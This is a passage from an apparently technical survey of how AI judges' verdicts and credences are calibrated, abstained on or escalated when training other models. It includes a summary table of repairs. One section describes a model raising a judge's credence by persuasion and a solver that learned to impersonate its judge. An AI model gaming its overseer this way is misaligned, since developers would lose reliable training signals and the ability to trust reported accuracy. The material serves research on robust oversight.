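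The correction failed on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the small model usually got wrong, the judge's average reward was 0.28, but just 17% of the answers were right. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with training on the answer key.

A change in the base rate can cause an error like this. The correction was based on labeled answers that were right 36% of the time. In a set where only 17% are right, a corrected credence of 0.5 should fall to 0.27, provided that right answers look the same to the judge in both sets and wrong answers do too. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. This helped somewhat on programming, where a hundred new labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

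A detector can look well calibrated on average but be poorly calibrated on individual benchmarks. Suppose it gives every case a credence of 0.5, and failures make up 80% of the cases in one benchmark and 20% in another of the same size. The detector looks perfectly calibrated overall but is off by 30 percentage points in each. Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this in September 2026. When they pooled 31 benchmarks, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047, but its median error within a benchmark was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 expected from chance alone in samples of that size. Jev generally ranked the cases well, but its average credence typically missed a benchmark's true failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

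This is harder to manage in a chain, because training changes the answers the judge receives. A correction fitted at the start is based on the early model's answers, so developers may have to collect new labels each time the model improves or moves on to harder problems.

### Letting the judge abstain or ask for help

A judge can also withhold its verdict when it isn't sure. Jung and colleagues show how to attach a guarantee to the verdicts that remain. Using a few hundred comparisons with human labels, they start with a very strict confidence threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they calculate an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people in the cases where it gives a verdict. They stop before this limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate.

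The limit has to account for chance. If a judge makes 5 errors in 100 accepted cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 10%. Even if the judge makes no errors, it takes 59 accepted cases to rule out an error rate above 5%.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labeled examples, the judge agrees with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases it accepts. The user chooses α and δ. The labeled examples must be a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will face.

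In their cascade, a small model judges first and passes a case to a stronger model when its confidence is too low. If even the strongest model's confidence is too low, the cascade gives no verdict. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people rate chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% and δ set at 10%, the cascade judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of trials. So the guarantee doesn't require a calibrated judge, although a better confidence measure lets the judge accept more cases.

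In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) add a web search for judging factual answers. An unsure judge reads the top three search results and tries again, and the new verdict must meet a second threshold to be accepted. With an allowed error rate of 20%, this raised the share of cases one judge accepted on a difficult set of questions from 7% to 82%. At 5%, the judges accepted almost nothing on the harder sets. But the search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

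Their error bound applies to two thresholds fixed in advance. In the experiments, they instead searched the labeled data for the pair that accepted the most cases, which favors pairs that happened to do well on that sample. They describe a stricter version that corrects for the search, but the observed error rates stayed within the targets even without the correction. In the main results, another language model labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, so the bound limits errors against that model's verdicts.

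Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee still held for responses from chatbots that had contributed no labeled examples. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and stayed within the targets, although most of the top results had changed. Neither group tested a model that was learning during training how to get its answers past the judge.

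Letting the judge abstain limits false confidence in the next model in the chain but doesn't remove it. If 95% of the accepted verdicts are right, a model that treats them all as certain is overconfident by five percentage points on average. The model also gets no training target for the cases where the judge abstained, which are the ones that could train it to express uncertainty. Developers can send those cases to a person, but if that person can only answer yes or no, their uncertainty is lost too.

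Guo and colleagues found that the more confident half of Jev's decisions had a median accuracy of 93%, compared with 79% for all its decisions. A developer could train the model on Jev's verdicts for that half and on its credences for the rest, so that the model learns from every case.

### Can a stated credence be trusted?

The most serious objection to passing credences is that a judge's stated number may mean very little. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo stated higher confidence in a right choice than in a wrong one only 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Recalibration could lower its average confidence to 72%, the share of its choices that were right, but every case would then get almost the same number, which is hardly better than a verdict. An overconfident credence that is reliably higher for stronger claims is much more useful, because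 labels can be used to correct its scale.

Developers can check for this before training by using a sample with known answers to measure both how well the credences match the truth and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. For questions that nobody can answer, they have to rely on easier questions of the same type, where the base rate may differ.

People also find it hard to put a number on their doubt, but comparisons may be easier. A reviewer who can't decide between 0.6 and 0.7 may still know whether they would rather bet on the proof or on a lottery with a 65% chance of winning. If a computer picks the lottery's odds at random, the reviewer's choice is a random-threshold verdict, and they never have to state a probability. Asking several reviewers for a plain yes or no also avoids numbers, but it hides any doubt they all share.

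The third concern is that a model rewarded with the judge's credence can raise that credence by persuasion. A threshold also rewards persuasion, but only when it moves the judge's credence across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a model gains nothing by raising the credence from 0.6 to 0.9, but gains a full point by raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. If the reward is the credence itself, the model gains 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Rewarding credence therefore removes the large gain at the threshold but adds a smaller incentive to persuade everywhere else, including for answers the judge would have accepted anyway.

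Agnihotri and Kapoor looked for such exploitation and found none. Over 100 training steps, the calibrated judge's average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy. On the hard problems, where the run lasted 50 steps, the judge consistently accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers. Longer training could still lead to exploitation, since the solver in Google DeepMind's debate study learned to impersonate its judge. An adversary that argues against the answer, as in market making, may reduce the risk. Regular checks against new true labels would show whether the judge's credence was rising faster than accuracy.

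| Repair | Loss it addresses | Label cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the credence | Different credences merge at the threshold | None to pass it; some true labels to check it | The credence is wrong, or the model raises it by persuasion |
| Market making and self-resolving markets | The judge's credence leaves out evidence that others have | No true labels; market making needs a person's final credence for each question | The final belief is mistaken, or the judges share errors |
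| Sampled verdict or random threshold | The pipeline can carry only one bit | No true labels; about 370 verdicts for each kind of claim | Noise, and majority votes that undo the repair |
| Judgment distributions, probes and panels | The top answer hides the judge's doubt | None to read probabilities; a few examples for simulated annotators; thousands of labels for probes | Shared errors, and too much caution on easy cases |
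| Recalibration | False confidence, but not merged claims | About 100 to 1,000 true labels, and more when the cases change | A different base rate |
| Abstention and escalation | The judge has to give a verdict when unsure | About 400 to 1,000 labels | Few accepted cases at low error rates, and no target for the rest |
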